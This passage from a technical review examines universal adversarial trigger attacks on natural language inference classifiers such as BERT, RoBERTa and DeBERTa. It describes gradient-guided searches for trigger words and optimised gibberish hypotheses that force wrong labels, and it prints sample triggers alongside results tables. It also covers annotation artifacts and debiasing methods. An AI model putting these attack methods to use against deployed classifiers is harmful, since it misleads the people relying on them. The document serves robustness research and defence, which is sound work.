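The small number of trigger words is a more serious limit. Their tables show only seven: "nobody", "no", "cats", "cat", "joyously", "celebrating" and "anxiously". They report accuracy for each label's set of triggers, not for each word. An average of 25.8% could come from several words with about the same effect, or from one very damaging word and one fairly weak one. Testing a thousand pairs per label makes the average precise for these words but is little help in predicting the effect of others.

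The control is also slightly ambiguous. Verma and Agarwal say they selected random words from SNLI's vocabulary while "ensuring a uniform distribution across all three classes". This may mean that they spread the words evenly over the three sets of test pairs, or that they favoured words that occur about equally often with each label in the training data. If they favoured such words, the control is milder than a plain random draw, and the loss of 7 points understates the effect of an arbitrary word.

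### Triggers taken from BERT itself

The closest white-box experiment on a larger encoder inserts several words instead of one. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on MultiNLI to find which connections between tokens its predictions depended on. A large attention weight is a poor guide, because the model can attend strongly to a separator token that contributes nothing to the answer. They scaled the attention weights in a layer from zero to their actual values in 20 steps, added up the gradient of the model's output with respect to each weight at each step, and multiplied the sum by the weight. A connection scores highly if it is active and the output is sensitive to it.

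Hao and colleagues computed these scores for 3,000 examples. From each one they took the words joined by the highest-scoring connections, always fewer than five tokens, and inserted them into other pairs at the same relative positions. The table shows accuracy in per cent with the three strongest sets of words for each label:

| Correct label | No trigger | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
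| Entailment | 82.9 | with, math: 0.8 | light, morning: 1.8 | floods, Iowa, ice, Florida: 3.0 |
| Neutral | 82.0 | floods, Iowa, ice, Florida: 34.8 | never, but: 47.4 | Massachusetts, Mexico: 51.5 |
| Contradiction | 84.9 | also, sometimes, S: 34.2 | nobody, should, not: 39.8 | do, well, Usually, but: 41.8 |

Trigger words lowered entailment accuracy almost to zero on a standard BERT, as they had on ESIM. The effect was weaker on RTE, a much smaller inference data set with only two labels, where the strongest trigger lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 9.6% on entailment pairs but only from 65.7% to 59.5% on the other pairs. Hao and colleagues suggest that entailment is vulnerable because models rely heavily on matching words between the two sentences.

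The placement of "with" and "math" partly determines how much of the damage on MultiNLI is real error. Hao and colleagues say in their introduction that they added the pattern to the premise, but in their results they say the words went into the second sentence, which is normally the hypothesis. Extra information in a premise can't undo an entailment, so if the words were in the premise, almost all of the fall to 0.8% would be errors. If they were in the hypothesis, "with math" can count as an unsupported claim that makes neutral the right answer. The words seem more likely to have gone into the hypothesis, because phrases added to the premise barely affected BERT in the stress tests.

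The contradiction results are the most surprising, because single words had so little effect on contradiction pairs. Inserting a word that adds to a claim leaves the contradiction in place, but some of these words weaken the claim instead. "The dogs are sitting" contradicts a premise in which the dogs are running, but "the dogs sometimes sit" doesn't. "Usually" has a similar effect, and "not" can reverse the claim. Some of the 43 to 51 points lost may therefore come from defensible answers.

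Hao and colleagues didn't test random words in the same positions. They also seem to have ranked the triggers by how much they lowered accuracy, since accuracy rises from the first trigger to the third for every label and data set they attacked. If so, the table shows only the most damaging of up to 3,000 candidates. But they took each candidate from a single example and never optimised it across many pairs, so a search that did might find stronger ones. They add that the effect is sensitive to the order and position of the inserted words, which makes these triggers harder to reuse than "nobody" at the front of a sentence.

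### The missing white-box test

A limited search found no study that uses the gradients of a BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa or ModernBERT model fine-tuned for natural language inference to find single-word triggers. It also found no trigger tests published in 2025 or 2026 on such a model. Arockiaraj and colleagues (2026) developed their method on sentiment analysis, and their natural language inference figures appear to come from ESIM. The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) covers an attack on claim checking that Atanasova and colleagues published in 2020. That attack searched for single-word triggers on RoBERTa-base, but with a different task and data set.

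Several plausible claims therefore have no direct support:

- A single word can bring a BERT or RoBERTa inference model close to zero accuracy on entailment pairs. Hao and colleagues needed at least two words, and Verma and Agarwal's transferred words left ELECTRA-small at 25.8%.
- Pretrained encoders resist triggers better than recurrent networks. ELECTRA-small did better than ESIM, but the attackers had optimised the words against ESIM.
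- Larger or newer encoders resist single-word triggers better than small ones. Verma and Agarwal tested only one size, and ModernBERT doesn't appear in any of these attacks.

The closest evidence for large encoders is RoBERTa-large's loss of accuracy on the stress-test phrases, which nobody had optimised.

### Replacing the whole hypothesis

In 2023, Lin and colleagues attacked larger encoders with a different kind of string. They replaced the hypothesis for every premise with the same five-token string, aiming to make the model predict entailment each time.

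The search adapts the 2019 method to whole strings. Each run starts from a random hypothesis from the data set, cut to five tokens. In each of 20 rounds, it tries the 20 tokens that the gradient ranks highest at each position, using a batch of 256 premises.

Each run returns its 50 best strings, and ten runs with different starting points give 500 strings per model. The search tests up to 20,000 strings (10 runs × 20 rounds × 5 positions × 20 candidates), which takes about 5 million predictions.

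A string's success rate is the share of premises that the model labels as entailing it. The calculation includes every premise, whatever the correct label of its original pair, because the string replaces the original hypothesis.

Lin and colleagues ran this attack on the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, each fine-tuned on SNLI and on MultiNLI. For every model, the 500 strings had a mean success rate above 79%, and more than three quarters of the strings succeeded on over 70% of premises. The researchers measured these rates on 256 premises, then tested the best string for each model on full evaluation sets. The rates are in per cent:

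| Model | Best string on SNLI | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | individuals physically something geographicallymered | 100.0 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| BERT-large | of lungs Ad bearing a | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | sufficientAbility humanoid circumstanceUSE | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | a exceeds lowly herein1974 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
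| DeBERTa-v3-base | footed humans mobilised locomotionAthletic | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | corporeal individuals Emotionally humPub | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.4 |

(Some strings look shorter than five words because tokens run together without a space. The MultiNLI columns use a different string for each model, such as "bakeryple encounters words referring" for BERT-large.)

Higher clean accuracy did not protect models against the most effective string. DeBERTa-v3-large, the most accurate of the six models on SNLI, classified a gibberish string as entailed by 99.9% of premises. The rates were nearly identical on the matched and mismatched sets, so the strings' effect doesn't depend on the genre of the premise.

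The mean is a little less reliable than the number of strings implies. Within one run, most candidates differ from the current string by a single token, so the 50 strings it returns are probably similar to one another. The mean is then based on closer to ten independent attempts per model than 500. Lin and colleagues also report no success rate for random five-token strings, which would show how often unoptimised gibberish fools these models.

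### Is every acceptance an error?

Lin and colleagues argue that their strings are safe to score because no string can be entailed by every premise. This isn't quite right, since every premise entails a tautology. A more practical worry is that very vague statements follow from most premises, and the SNLI strings are full of general words for people and bodies, such as "individuals", "humanoid", "humans" and "corporeal". Most photograph captions describe people doing something, and a generous reader could take "individuals physically something" as a broken way of saying that.

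That generosity doesn't explain a 100% success rate, because SNLI also contains captions such as "A black dog and a goose swim in the water", which don't entail "footed humans mobilised locomotion" on any reading. The strings seem to exploit the models' readiness to treat a vague description as entailed, even when it doesn't fit the premise. This interpretation is based on the words in the table, and Lin and colleagues didn't test it.

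They also tried complete, grammatical sentences. They tested every hypothesis in the development data against many premises and kept the 300 that the model most often accepted. On MultiNLI, these sentences worked only against BERT-large. Vagueness is a bigger problem here, because a sentence like "There is a person" would truly follow from a large share of SNLI captions.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues worked on one premise at a time. They took BERT-base trained on SNLI and searched for the string with the highest probability of being entailed by "A young man is standing staring at something." The search produced "a human person was standing. at thisceded", to which the model gave an entailment probability of 99.5%. When the hypothesis was an exact copy of the premise, the clearest possible entailment, the probability was 97.0%. The difference is small, but a garbled paraphrase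 should not score higher than an exact copy. Fine-tuning teaches the model to separate three kinds of ordinary sentence and gives it no examples of strings like this one.

### Why the percentages don't rank the attacks

Verma and Agarwal's inserted triggers, which mostly drive predictions away from entailment, turned 71% to 82% of ELECTRA-small's correct entailment answers into errors. Lin and colleagues' replacement strings, which produce entailment predictions, succeeded on more than 79% of premises on average. The two rates therefore measure almost opposite effects.

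The difference in direction probably has a lot to do with how much of the input the attacker controls. An inserted word has to work with thousands of hypotheses that other people wrote. If the premise is that a man is running and the hypothesis is that he is asleep, putting a word in front of the hypothesis can't remove the conflict. An attacker who replaces the hypothesis avoids this problem and only needs a string that works across different premises. That attacker also has far more strings to choose from. BERT's vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 30,000 single-token triggers and about 2.4 × 10²² five-token strings.

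The attackers' access differed too. Lin and colleagues optimised each string on the model they attacked, while Verma and Agarwal attacked ELECTRA-small with words taken from ESIM. A white-box search on ELECTRA-small could find words with a higher success rate. Lin and colleagues didn't test their strings on other models, where they might do worse. Both groups then retrained their models on attacked examples and report that the attacks lost most of their effectiveness.

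## Word–label correlations in the training data, and training that discounts them

The workers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI had to produce three hypotheses for every premise, and many of them settled into quick ways of doing it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, describe several:

- For entailment, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for "dog" or "instrument" for "guitar".
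- For neutral, they added something that the premise doesn't mention, often an adjective such as "sad" or "tall", or a reason.
- For contradiction, they used negation, or a word like "sleeping" that rules out almost any activity.

"Cat" is also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of the photographs show dogs. A poster by Gururangan and colleagues gives a typical contradiction, in which the premise describes an older man in a red cap and the hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap."

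The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of an entailed hypothesis, "There are animals outdoors", replaces "dogs" with "animals" and drops the number. Both "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words that best predict entailment in SNLI. Their neutral example adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and adding a purpose became a common way to write neutral hypotheses.

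If "nobody" is correlated with the contradiction label regardless of the premise, a model can lower its training loss by learning that association. Inserting the word in front of an entailed hypothesis would then push the prediction towards contradiction. This is the usual explanation of why trigger words work.

### Guessing the label without the premise

A hypothesis-only classifier receives only the hypothesis as input, in both training and testing. If the words of the hypothesis carried no information about the label, it could do no better than always predicting the most frequent label.

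Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words and otherwise ignores their order. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a recurrent network. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Classifier | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
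| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| Recurrent network, hypothesis only | 69.0 | 55.5 | 55.2 |

Both classifiers label about two thirds of SNLI correctly from the hypothesis alone. They label just over half of MultiNLI correctly, so its hypotheses are less predictive of their labels. The matched and mismatched scores on MultiNLI are close, so the cues also work across genres.

Fine-tuned encoders learn these cues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained on hypotheses alone scored 72% on the paper's SNLI evaluation set. That is only 5 points above fastText, so most of the usable information seems to lie in single words and short phrases. The paper also reports that hypothesis-only classifiers do well on data sets whose hypotheses were written by large language models, so replacing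 crowd workers with these models doesn't remove the problem.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten data sets, and on four of them the hypothesis-only model did no better than always guessing the most frequent label. None of those four contained hypotheses that people had written to fit a requested label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote hypotheses this way. The model also scored 86% against a baseline of 65% on a data set that a program had built from templates, so asking people to write hypotheses isn't the only cause of the gains.

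A model may not depend on these cues even if it could exploit them, so Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. They tested three models that take both sentences as input. ESIM, the recurrent network used in most of the trigger searches, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy pairs and 71.3% on its hard pairs. On MultiNLI's matched set, it scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

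Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The 21-point gap on SNLI supports this, although some hard pairs may simply be harder. ESIM's 71.3% accuracy on the hard pairs is good evidence that it also uses the premise, because following fastText's guesses would give 0% on those pairs. ESIM evidently combines the premise with cues in the hypothesis, so a strong enough cue could outweigh the premise.

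### Measuring how strongly a word goes with a label

The simplest measure of a word–label correlation is the share of a word's occurrences in hypotheses that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the word and label's joint probability with what it would be if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

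Since p(word, label) equals p(word) · p(label | word), this simplifies to:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

PMI is zero if the label is equally common with and without the word, and positive if it is more common with the word.

Verma and Agarwal give p(contradiction | nobody) as 0.96 in SNLI. The three labels are about equally common, so p(contradiction) is about one third. The pointwise mutual information between "nobody" and contradiction is therefore about ln(0.96 / 0.333), or 1.06. The maximum with three equally common labels is ln 3, or 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

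Verma and Agarwal list p(label | word) for six of their triggers and six of the random words in their control. The PMI column below follows from their figures and a base rate of one third:

| Word | Inserted into pairs labelled | Most common label in SNLI | p(label \| word) | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody (trigger) | entailment | contradiction | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| no (trigger) | entailment | contradiction | 0.83 | 0.91 |
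| cats (trigger) | neutral | contradiction | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| cat (trigger) | neutral | contradiction | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| joyously (trigger) | contradiction | neutral | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| celebrating (trigger) | contradiction | neutral | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| diners (random) | entailment | neutral | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| hands (random) | entailment | contradiction | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| road (random) | neutral | neutral | 0.40 | 0.18 |
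| mass (random) | neutral | entailment | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| remain (random) | contradiction | neutral | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| rose (random) | contradiction | neutral | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Rare words inflate both measures. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, has p = 1 and a PMI of 1.10, so three sentences would be enough to rank it above "nobody". To prevent this, Gururangan and colleagues use add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 imaginary occurrences of each word with each label. The rare word then has 103 contradictions out of 303 occurrences, and its PMI falls to 0.02. The PMI of a word with 960 contradictions out of 1,000 occurrences falls only from 1.06 to 0.89.

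Even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly uncommon. The five words with the highest smoothed PMI for contradiction each occur in 0.1% to 3.2% of SNLI's contradiction hypotheses, and together they occur in at most about 6%. The corresponding maximum for MultiNLI is about 18%. A hypothesis-only classifier that gets 67% right must therefore use many cues, most of them weaker than "nobody".

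Hypothesis length also correlates with the label. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that crowd workers often wrote entailments by deleting words from the premise. Every word also occurs in the premise in 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, compared with 0.2% of the others.

### Are triggers just giveaway words?

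Wallace and colleagues argued in 2019 that trigger words are largely words that correlate with a label in the training data, at least in SNLI. They ranked all the words in SNLI's hypotheses by smoothed pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label, then looked up the words that their trigger search had found. The search uses the model's gradients and not word counts, so there would be no reason for its results to match the PMI rankings unless the model had learned the correlations.

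All ten listed triggers that push predictions towards contradiction are in the top 3% for that label, and "nobody" ranks first. Of the ten that push towards neutral, eight are in the top 2%, including "joyously", "favorite" and "winning". The exceptions are "underpaid", at the 75th percentile, and "adoptive", at the 27th.

For entailment, the match is much looser. "Least", "near", "device", "objects" and "not" are in the top 5%, but "environments" is at the 31st percentile and "conspicuous" at the 22nd. These words are weak evidence for or against a match, because attacks aimed at entailment mostly failed and the search returns words even when it finds no effective ones.

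"Adoptive" may be too rare in SNLI for smoothed PMI to show any correlation, but the attacked models represent related words by similar vectors. The same list of neutral triggers includes "siblings" and "brothers", both in the top 0.2%. If workers often made a hypothesis neutral by inventing a family relationship, a model could extend what it had learned about "siblings" to "adoptive". This would explain how a word with hardly any correlation of its own can act as a trigger, but nobody seems to have tested it.

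Wallace and colleagues also took words with high PMI for contradiction, without any search, and put them in front of entailed hypotheses. The decomposable attention model's accuracy fell from 89.46% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". The best trigger found by search, "nobody", lowered it to 0.15%. An attacker who can count words in the training data could therefore do nearly as well as one with access to the model's gradients.

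"No" is the least convincing of the three, since a reader could take it as a denial of the hypothesis. "Tv" can't be read that way, so a model that answers contradiction because of it is wrong on almost any reading. Wallace and colleagues report only accuracy for these words, not which labels the model predicted. If "tv" mostly moved predictions to neutral, some of the new answers would be defensible, and the result wouldn't show that the model relies on the word's correlation with the contradiction label.

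The bigger weakness is the comparison, which includes three words with high PMI and none with low PMI. Even "spaghetti", which other researchers picked by hand, cut ESIM's accuracy on entailment pairs to 20%. To show that the correlation causes the drop in accuracy, someone would need to insert words from the whole range of PMI and check that accuracy falls further as PMI rises.

Verma and Agarwal's experiment on ELECTRA-small comes closest to this. The listed triggers have PMI values of at least 0.86, the listed random words have values of at most 0.62, and the triggers did far more damage. But the triggers came from a search on ESIM, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a high correlation from the effect of whatever else made ESIM vulnerable to them.

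The argument also does not cover every trigger. The two words that lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI entailment pairs to 0.8% were "with" and "math", and neither is an obvious sign of any label. Word–label correlations explain most of the single-word triggers on SNLI and which label they shift predictions toward. It is unknown how much these correlations explain on MultiNLI, where the label is harder to predict from the hypothesis alone.

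### Taking the premise away from a trained encoder

A 2020 result from Aspillaga and colleagues seems to contradict this. They fine-tuned large encoders on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, then tested them on the development set with the premises removed. If the encoders relied on words that correlate with a label, they should have scored well above 35.4%, the accuracy from always guessing the most frequent label on the matched set. BERT scored 35.5%, XLNet 35.4% and RoBERTa 35.2%, while the stacked recurrent network from the stress tests scored 45.2%. Aspillaga and colleagues take these scores as proof that the encoders learn to relate the two sentences.

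A classifier trained on hypotheses alone learns to use whatever information about the label they contain, so its score measures that information. An encoder trained on pairs has never seen an empty premise, so its score on such input depends on how the malformed pair affects its predictions. The effect may be so strong that the words of the hypothesis make no difference.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that:

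- an empty premise adds 6 to the entailment logit;
- "nobody" adds 4 to the contradiction logit;
- for a certain pair with its real premise, entailment leads contradiction by 3.

Without a premise, the model appears unaffected by "nobody" because it predicts entailment with or without the word in the hypothesis, as 6 is more than 4. With the real premise, inserting "nobody" turns a lead of 3 into a deficit of 1, and the prediction flips.

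The scores fit this account. A model that gave every hypothesis the most frequent label would score 35.4%, and all three encoders are within 0.2 points of that. Aspillaga and colleagues call this an unbiased guess, but they don't report which labels the models predicted. A table of predictions would show whether each model gave almost every hypothesis the same label.

The test rules out that encoders ignore the premise and classify the hypothesis alone. But it can't show that giveaway words have no effect on them when a premise is present, as it is in every trigger attack.

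### Why contradiction pairs resist

Triggers do much less damage to contradiction pairs than to the others, and there are three explanations for this.

A fixed trigger can't exploit the overlap bias that Wallace and colleagues suspect, which explains why triggers almost never turn contradictions into entailments. The bias doesn't explain why so few contradictions become neutral, since a neutral prediction doesn't require shared words. With triggers, ELECTRA-small classified 33% of entailment pairs as neutral but only 16% of contradiction pairs.

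Verma and Agarwal point instead to words already in the hypothesis that signal its label. By their count, the five words most correlated with each label occur 312 times in contradictions, 128 times in neutral hypotheses and 57 times in entailments. A contradiction that contains "sleeping" already has a strong cue to its label, which a trigger such as "joyously" has to overcome.

The counts are consistent with the explanation, but they are too small to account for the result. Verma and Agarwal don't state which data they counted. At most 31% of the contradictions contain one of the five words if they counted only their roughly 1,000 test pairs per label, and at most about 9% do if they counted the whole development set. ELECTRA-small still got 84% of contradiction pairs right under attack, so most of the pairs it got right contain none of these words. Weaker cues could explain those pairs,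 but that explanation needs more than five words.

The third explanation is that the model's prediction is correct, since adding content to a contradiction pair leaves the contradiction in place. This can only be a partial explanation, because a five-word trigger reduced ESIM's accuracy on these pairs to 13%.

All three could be true at once, and they could carry different weight in different models. Two experiments would help to separate them:

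| Experiment on contradiction pairs | Overlap bias | Giveaway words | Correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the trigger and compare pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right with pairs that it gets wrong | Little difference if overlap is equal | The pairs it gets wrong flip much more often | Little difference |
| Join a copy of the premise to the hypothesis with "and" | Many predictions change to entailment | Pairs with strong cues stay contradictions | All stay contradictions |

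The first experiment would take little work, because Gururangan and colleagues have released the hard pairs for both data sets. The second does not change the correct label, because the premise entails itself and the rest of the hypothesis is still false. It isn't a trigger attack, since the inserted words differ from pair to pair. None of the trigger studies reports results for either experiment.

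### Editing a feature out

A model could have learned a correlation that appears in its training data, but it takes an experiment on the model to tell whether it did. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava published UNMASK, a procedure that separates finding correlations in the data from testing whether the model learned them. They applied it to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on MultiNLI.

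To search for correlations, the researchers first gave GPT-4o batches from 5,000 training pairs, without their labels, and had it propose surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It wrote each pattern as a line of Python that is true or false for any pair, such as a test for more than two shared words. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code from the 625 candidates, leaving 172. They kept patterns that were significantly correlated with a label in both 70% of the data and the other 30%, then selected the ten that scored best on strength, frequency and precision.

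In the second step, GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, labelled each new pair without seeing the intended label, and the researchers discarded the edit if the two labels differed. They then measured how far the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the label that goes with the pattern. They concluded that the classifier uses a pattern if the average drop was more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant.

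The table shows the ten patterns. An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present. The drop is in percentage points.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Share of that label's pairs with the pattern | Average drop | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | 15.0 | both |
| Shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | 13.2 | both |
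| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | 11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | 11.1 | both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | 7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | 8.6 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | 6.8 | BERT |
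| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | 6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | 10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | 7.4 | neither |

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs. Shared words had the largest effects, which is evidence for the overlap bias. Both encoders also use negation words in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, so word–label correlations affect fine-tuned encoders as well as the recurrent networks in the early trigger studies.

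The negation cue is weaker in MultiNLI than "nobody" is in SNLI. When a MultiNLI hypothesis contains a negation word, the label is contradiction 53% of the time, which gives a PMI of 0.46. Relying on this cue leads to errors even on ordinary test pairs. BERT got 84.6% of the matched set right overall, but only 62% of the 87 neutral pairs with a negation word. RoBERTa got 71% of those pairs right.

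The tenth pattern has the highest odds ratio of all, but the test of whether the model uses it was inconclusive. The average drop of 7.4 points is larger than for two of the confirmed patterns, but it was not statistically significant. The test used only 27 edited pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test that small would detect an effect of the observed size about a third of the time. They cite the pattern as evidence that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data, which is true in principle but not established by this example.

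The same caution applies to parts of the difference between BERT and RoBERTa. The difference looks real for the pattern with "there" or "is" in the premise, because RoBERTa's average change was close to zero over 78 pairs. The evidence for the other two patterns that only BERT uses comes from 75 and 47 pairs.

Ravuru and Srivastava checked label preservation more carefully than most trigger studies have. A human reviewer read 50 of the edited NLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label and five were borderline. When a pair contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

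Some edits also remove the listed words without removing the negation. In one hypothesis, "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" may take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown". The code for negation words lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the edit counts as a removal. If "cannot" affects BERT's predictions much as "no" does, the measured drop understates how much BERT relies on negation.

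The drop for negation words also can't be used to estimate how much damage a trigger does. Ravuru and Srivastava removed negation from real contradictions, where the rest of the pair still supports the contradiction label, whereas an attacker inserts negation into pairs with a different label.

### Product of experts

If a model learns unwanted cues because they lower the training loss, one remedy is to change the loss so that they no longer help. In a product of experts, a small "bias" model sees only the cues, and its predictions are multiplied by those of the main model during training:

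p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) · p_m(y | x) / Σ_k [ p_b(k | x) · p_m(k | x) ]

Here p_b is the bias model's probability, p_m is the main model's, and the sum over the three labels k makes the resulting probabilities add up to one. Training minimises −log p(y | x) for the correct label y. At test time, the main model predicts alone.

Suppose the input contains "nobody", and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.96 and the other two labels 0.02 each. The main model hasn't learned anything yet and gives each label one third. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 again.

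If the correct label is contradiction, the loss is 0.04, and the derivative for the main model's contradiction logit is 0.96 − 1, or −0.04. In ordinary training the derivative would be 0.33 − 1, or −0.67, which is about 17 times larger. If the correct label is entailment, the derivative for the entailment logit is 0.02 − 1, or −0.98, about one and a half times its ordinary size. The main model therefore learns less from pairs where the cue predicts the correct label and more from pairs where it predicts the wrong one.

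The main model then only has to learn what the bias model leaves out. If "nobody" were the only evidence about a pair, the best main model would give the three labels equal probabilities, because the bias model already accounts for the whole 0.96. The main model can still learn that "Nobody wears a cap" contradicts a premise about a man in a cap, since that depends on both sentences.

Ravuru and Srivastava gave the bias model only the patterns they had confirmed. In a second version, they also gave more weight to training pairs with rare combinations of pattern and label, such as an entailed hypothesis with a negation word. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The three middle columns show accuracy on the HANS pairs where a rule about shared words gives the wrong answer.

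| Model and training | HANS, all pairs | Any words from premise | Unbroken stretch | Clause or phrase | MultiNLI neutral pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 62.1 |
| BERT, product of experts | 63.8 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, same with weighting | 65.0 | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 73.2 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 74.5 | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
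| RoBERTa, product of experts | 78.0 | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 77.0 |
| RoBERTa, same with weighting | 78.6 | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 77.0 |

With weighting, BERT gained 12.58 points on HANS and lost at most 1.2 points on MultiNLI's matched set. RoBERTa gained about 4 points on HANS. The corrected BERT still got nearly two thirds of the misleading HANS pairs wrong, and an untreated RoBERTa did better than any corrected BERT. BERT's score in the last column rose by 11 points, or about ten of the 87 pairs.

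The researchers also tried a bias model that used only the ten single words with the highest PMI. In one training run, it raised BERT's HANS score to 60.5%, most of the gain achieved with the confirmed patterns. This is surprising because HANS tests reliance on words shared by the premise and hypothesis, not on words that give away the label. Part of the benefit may come from shifting training toward difficult pairs in general, regardless of which features the bias model uses.

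### Retraining the last layer on balanced groups

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 against deleting the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a false cue for those labels. They preferred balancing each cue across the labels.

Last-layer retraining applies this idea after ordinary fine-tuning. It freezes the encoder and retrains only the small classification layer. The method works as follows for a cue such as a negation word in the hypothesis:

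1. Divide the training pairs into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of the cue.
2. Draw the same number of pairs from every group.
3. Retrain the classification layer on this sample.

In the sample, one third of the hypotheses with negation are contradictions, so the cue's PMI with every label is zero. Negation alone therefore doesn't help predict the label, and training doesn't lead the new layer to give it weight. This method can work only if the encoder's output vector also contains enough information about how the two sentences relate, because the encoder is frozen and training can't add that information.

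The method worked well for Ravuru and Srivastava on a data set of toxic comments, where it raised BERT's accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59% to 72%. It failed on NLI, where BERT lost 3.4 points on MultiNLI's matched set and its accuracy on the hardest combination of label and negation fell from 62% to 38%. RoBERTa's results hardly changed. The researchers attribute the failure to NLI's shortcuts being spread over all three labels in ways that a new last layer can't undo. When they retrained the whole of BERT on the balanced groups, it reached 68.6% on the hardest combination and 56.8% on HANS, which was better than ordinary training but worse than product of experts.

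They also repeated the editing experiment on the corrected BERT models. Last-layer retraining reduced the average effect of removing the patterns by 62% and product of experts by 52%, with large differences between training runs. Last-layer retraining therefore weakened the cues more but did worse on the pairs where the cues mislead. A model can become less sensitive to a word without getting better at the task, for example by becoming less certain about all its predictions. Anyone testing these methods against triggers would need to report clean accuracy and the random-word control alongside the attack result.

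Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test their corrected models on inputs with inserted triggers, and none of the trigger studies tests a model trained with either method. Verma and Agarwal mention training against a biased model as a known remedy, but they tested a different remedy.

Product of experts could plausibly help, because it discounts the correlations that most SNLI triggers exploit. How much it helps would depend on which correlations the bias model captures. UNMASK's list of negation words includes "no", "not", "never", "none" and "nothing" but not "nobody", and it misses capitalised words such as "No" at the start of a sentence. None of UNMASK's ten patterns covers "cats" or "sad", so the main model could still rely on those words. A hypothesis-only classifier would be a better bias model, since it could learn every word that correlates with a label.

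## Architecture, pretraining, model size and random variation

In the UNMASK experiments, BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same MultiNLI pairs, but BERT used nine of the ten shortcut patterns and RoBERTa used six. The shared training data can't explain this difference, which could come from pretraining, the tokenizer or chance. Comparisons with other encoders also introduce differences in architecture, size and length of fine-tuning. Few comparisons isolate the effect of one factor by holding the others fixed.

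### Architecture

In 2021, Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, compared network designs directly under trigger attack, although on sentiment and topic classification and not on inference. (This is not the Li group behind BERT-Attack.) They built three small classifiers:

- an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads the words in order;
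- a convolutional network, which looks for phrases of two to five words and keeps only the strongest match for each of its filters;
- a network with one layer of self-attention, the operation that BERT repeats in every layer.

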